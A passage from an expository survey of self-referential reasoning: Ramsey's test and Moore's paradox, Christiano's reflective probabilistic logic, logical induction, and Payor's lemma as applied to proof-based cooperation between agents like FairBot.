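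Suppose you accept that you believe p, and then consider p itself. Rejecting p would commit you to "I believe p, but p is false", which is irrational, and suspending judgment about p would be irrational for similar reasons. So you would accept p, and by Ramsey's test you should therefore accept "If I believe p, then p". This works for every p, so you should accept that you are infallible. By the same reasoning about "If p, then I believe p", you should accept that you are omniscient. Chalmers and Hájek conclude that Ramsey's test and the irrationality of claims like "I believe p, but p is false" together require rational people to credit themselves with the epistemic powers of a god.

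Nobody should accept this conclusion. Smullyan would call someone who did conceited, and under Thomason's other conditions that person would believe everything. Chalmers and Hájek point out that a related difficulty for the test was already known. You can sensibly accept "If my business partner is cheating on me, I will never know it," even though you couldn't accept that your partner is cheating and still think you don't know it.

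They also give a remedy in a footnote. Ramsey added that people who argue about "if p then q" are fixing their degrees of belief in q given p. On this version of the test, you should accept the conditional if P(q | p) is high. Suppose your beliefs about tomorrow's weather are right 80% of the time. Then the probability that it will rain, given that you believe it will, is 0.8, which doesn't make you infallible. In the first version, you imagine holding the belief and so take it to be true, whereas in the second you use your current degrees of belief to judge how likely such a belief is to be true.

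Leitgeb (2011), in *God − Moore = Ramsey*, describes the target of the criticism as a qualitative variant of Ramsey's test, one without probabilities. Williams (2012), in *Moore-paradoxical belief, conscious belief and the epistemic Ramsey test*, agrees that this test is faulty but attributes the fault to a supposition about conscious belief that one has to make in applying it, rather than to Moore's paradox. On this account, the test requires a rational person to think that anyone who is rational is infallible. That is the general inference from rational belief to truth, so if Williams is right, the test leads even more directly to a principle that no consistent reasoner can apply to its equals.

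### A probability function that describes itself

Conditional probabilities let you doubt your own beliefs, but they don't settle how accurately you can know your credences. Caie's argument shows that you can't always tell which side of 0.5 a credence is on. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found how much self-knowledge a coherent reasoner can have. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the result as a partial way around Tarski's theorem, since a language that can't contain its own truth predicate can still contain its own "subjective probability" function.

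Let P be a function that gives every sentence of a language a probability, obeys the laws of probability, and gives probability 1 to everything a certain theory proves. The language also has a symbol for P, so its sentences can describe the probabilities that P assigns. One would like P to be right about itself:

If a ≤ P(A) ≤ b, then P("a ≤ P(A) ≤ b") = 1

No such P exists, as *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* explains. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) = 1, then P assigns probability 1 to "P(G) = 1", which is equivalent to the negation of G, so P(G) = 0. If P(G) < 1, then P assigns probability 1 to "P(G) < 1", which is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1.

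Christiano and the other three replaced "≤" with "<":

If a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1

If P(A) is 0.5, this makes P certain that P(A) lies between 0.49 and 0.51 and within every narrower interval around 0.5. But P need not be certain that P(A) is exactly 0.5.

This slight imprecision prevents the contradiction. Let G be equivalent to "P(G) < 0.5", which is X with P in place of Ben. If P(G) were 0.3, P would assign probability 1 to "P(G) < 0.5" and therefore to G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were 0.7, P would assign probability 0 to G. So P(G) has to be exactly 0.5. An exact principle would then force P to assign probability 0 to G, but the imprecise one allows P to divide its probability between "P(G) is exactly 0.5" and "P(G) is very slightly less than 0.5".

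The proof that such a P exists uses a fixed-point theorem, as does the proof that reflective oracles exist. Each candidate for P determines a list of true statements that describe its own values to any finite precision. The theorem guarantees that some candidate assigns probability 1 to every statement on its own list.

Löb's theorem fails in this logic when high probability replaces provability. Let H be equivalent to "P(H) > 0.5". The theory then proves that if H has a probability above 0.5, H is true. A direct analogue of Löb's theorem would make H provable, like Henkin's sentence, but P can consistently assign H probability 0. In that case P assigns probability 1 to P(H) being below 0.5, and therefore to H being false. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* began as an attempt to prove a probabilistic version of the theorem that would cover sentences like H.

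If believing something means being more than 95% confident of it, Löb's proof fails where it combines two beliefs into a third. Abram Demski calculates in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023) that if you are more than 95% confident of X and more than 95% confident of "if X then Y", it follows only that you are more than 90% confident of Y. The fifth line of Löb's proof combines "if I believe ψ, then A" with "I believe ψ" in this way, so your confidence in A may be 95% or lower.

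Nothing would be lost at that line if the agent were certain of what it believed. But *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that a theory with some basic rules of probability becomes inconsistent if it includes the principle "if I am certain of A, I am certain that I am certain of A". The contradiction comes from a sentence λ equivalent to "I am not certain of λ". If I were certain of λ, I would be certain that I was certain of it, and therefore certain that λ was false. I can't be certain both of λ and that λ is false, so I am not certain of λ. That proves λ, so I am certain of it. The result doesn't rule out an agent that is always certain of its certainties, as long as its theory doesn't contain the principle.

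The 2013 construction has a similar gap. P satisfies the imprecise reflection principle, and ideally it would assign high probability to the claim that it does. But *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that P can't assign positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and also obeys a certain reflection principle stated in its own language. So P can be accurate about each of its credences and still assign probability zero to a general statement of its own accuracy.

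P is also impossible to compute. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* partly remedies this with a distribution that a program can approximate ever more closely and that assigns probability 1 to certain true statements about its own values. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers probability functions that are certain of every arithmetical truth, over a language that extends arithmetic, and proves that no formula of arithmetic defines one. Such a formula could be used to define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Tarski showed to be impossible. A reasoner that a program can carry out must therefore be less than certain of some truths about numbers.

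### Logical induction

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues designed such a reasoner in *Logical Induction* (2016). Standard probability theory isn't suited to uncertainty about mathematics, because it requires you to be at least as sure of a statement's logical consequences as you are of the statement itself. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, you have to be as sure of this as you are that 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would more sensibly give 7 a probability of about 10%.

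A *logical inductor* revises its probabilities every day while a separate process slowly lists theorems. The definition treats the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence A pays $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 0.5 means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The prices must prevent any trader whose strategy can be computed in polynomial time from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this condition by simulating the traders and setting prices at which they can gain almost nothing.

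A logical inductor that starts from PA comes to trust PA in a limited sense. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to PA having no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows. The same is true for ZFC, a stronger theory, if ZFC is consistent. So a reasoner can come to trust a stronger one from experience, which it could never do by proof. But the inductor's probability for the general statement "PA is consistent" never approaches 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to a philosopher who is confident about any particular computation but brings up non-standard numbers when asked about consistency in general.

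Logical inductors handle self-undermining sentences in the same way as Christiano's P. Suppose that for each day n there is a sentence equivalent to "the inductor's probability for this sentence on day n is below 0.8". The probability assigned to the nth sentence on day n converges to 0.8 as n grows. Each probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true, and traders would buy shares and push the price up. If it were clearly above, the sentence would be false, and they would sell. The price settles so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will be on.

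Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who can read your credences from a brain scan. The friend asks how likely you think this claim is: "At 10 am tomorrow, your credence in this claim will be below 80%." If you become very confident in the claim, your confidence should drop, and if you come to doubt it, your confidence should rise. You end up so near 80% that you don't know whether the scanner will show a credence below it.

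Two theorems then concern trust in one's future self. By the first, which is van Fraassen's principle in its averaged form, the inductor's probability for a sentence on day n comes to match the probability it expects to give that sentence on a chosen later day. The second says roughly:

P_now(A | P_later(A) > p) ≥ p

An inductor's probability for A, given that it will later be more than 95% confident of A, is about 95% or more, even if A now seems unlikely. This is the inference from belief to truth, stated in degrees of belief and applied to a reasoner that will have had more time to think.

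Taken literally, the formula is wrong about self-undermining sentences. Let A be equivalent to "P_later(A) < 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, A is false, so its probability given that condition should be 0. The theorem therefore uses a soft threshold, a weight that rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the later probability passes p. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as giving the present inductor only limited-precision access to its future beliefs. The inductor assigns A a very low probability given that the later probability will be exactly 0.5, but roughly 0.5 given that it will be extremely close to 0.5.

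The soft threshold also clarifies the original example, in which Ada couldn't defer to Ben when she learned that his credence in X was 0.3. A reasoner that had learned how such sentences work would instead have a credence in X very close to 0.5, and if Ada knew that credence only approximately, she would have no reason to prefer a different number.

For beliefs, logical induction answers much of Fallenstein's doubt that probabilities would be enough to remove the Löbian obstacle. But its guarantees cover long sequences of sentences that a program can generate, and they hold only in the long run. Ada can't use them to decide whether to trust a particular judgment on a particular day, and Garrabrant and colleagues give only poor bounds on how long she would have to wait. They call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and note that it doesn't make decisions.

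### Acting on trust without Löb's theorem

*Probabilistic Payor Lemma* points out that the failure of Löb's theorem for probabilities removes the obstacle to self-trust, but also removes the argument by which two FairBots cooperate. Agents that are merely confident of each other's cooperation can't use that argument.

*Payor's lemma*, named after James Payor, may be a replacement. In February 2023 Critch used it in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* to shorten a proof of group cooperation from about eighteen lines of logic to about six. The lemma states that if a theory proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) sets out the proof:

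1. x → (□x → x). This is ordinary logic.
2. □x → □(□x → x). This follows from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the hypothesis.
4. □x → x, by lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). The theory has proved line 4, so D1 applies.
6. x, by lines 3 and 5.

The proof needs neither D3 nor a self-referential sentence. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* explains it with a group of people, where x is "everyone in the group cooperates". The group is trustworthy if, whenever it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. The lemma's hypothesis is that everyone will cooperate if the group verifies that it is trustworthy. By the lemma, everyone cooperates.

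Demski's post adapts the proof to degrees of belief by reading □x as "the probability of x is above c", for a fixed c between 0 and 1. The loss of confidence that stopped Löb's proof doesn't occur here, because line 2 moves from x to "if □x, then x", which follows logically from x and is therefore at least as probable. The adapted proof needs only two rules: whatever the theory proves has probability 1, and if it proves "if A then B", B is at least as probable as A. A function that assigns probability 1 to everything satisfies both rules, but it would be useless as a guide to action. Demski left open whether the two rules are consistent with the other ordinary laws of probability, given that the theory can express statements about its own probabilities.

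*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* argues that Christiano's logic satisfies the rules. The delicate case is a sentence whose probability is exactly c, because P may then assign a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to the claim that the sentence's probability is above c. The post also concedes that any such P is uncomputable. In October 2024 its author added that the framing was "somewhat confused" but stood by some of the intuitions.

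Demski returned to the subject in November 2025 with *Comparing Payor & Löb*. Demski uses "reliability" for "if I believe x, then x" and "trust" for belief in one's own reliability. Löb's theorem then makes trusting one's belief in x equivalent to believing x, which can't be right for uncertain reasoners. You can think that your opinion about x is very probably accurate while giving x itself a low probability. Demski also objects that cooperation through Löb's theorem is fragile. Even if two agents are both nearly sure that two theories are sound, whether they cooperate can depend on which theory each uses to search for proofs.

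A proof-based agent can look for the best outcome that it can bring about by acting on a proof of that outcome. Demski tried to construct a similar procedure from Payor's lemma but did not find one for probabilistic beliefs. A commenter added that making a belief come true is worthwhile only if the outcome is good. It would be fatalism to bring about a disaster because one expects it, as when two CUPODs defect against each other.

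In March 2026 the post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* used the lemma to design a new FairBot, which cooperates if it proves "if my cooperation is provable, my opponent cooperates". The author found it easier to reason about than the original, because the proof that two copies cooperate involves fewer levels of hypothetical worlds. In July the author reported that the new program was just the original FairBot. If the new program finds the proof it searches for, PA can prove that it does, and therefore that the program's cooperation is provable. PA then proves that the opponent cooperates, which is the proof the original FairBot searches for.

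So Payor's lemma gives proof-based agents a simpler argument but, in this case, no new behaviour. It could be more useful for uncertain agents, but that work is unfinished. LessWrong's reference page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still introduces this application with the words "If it works out". The probabilistic lemma also uses only one probability function, while Ada and Ben each have their own credences. Before they could use the lemma to cooperate, they would need some reason to think that those credences agree.
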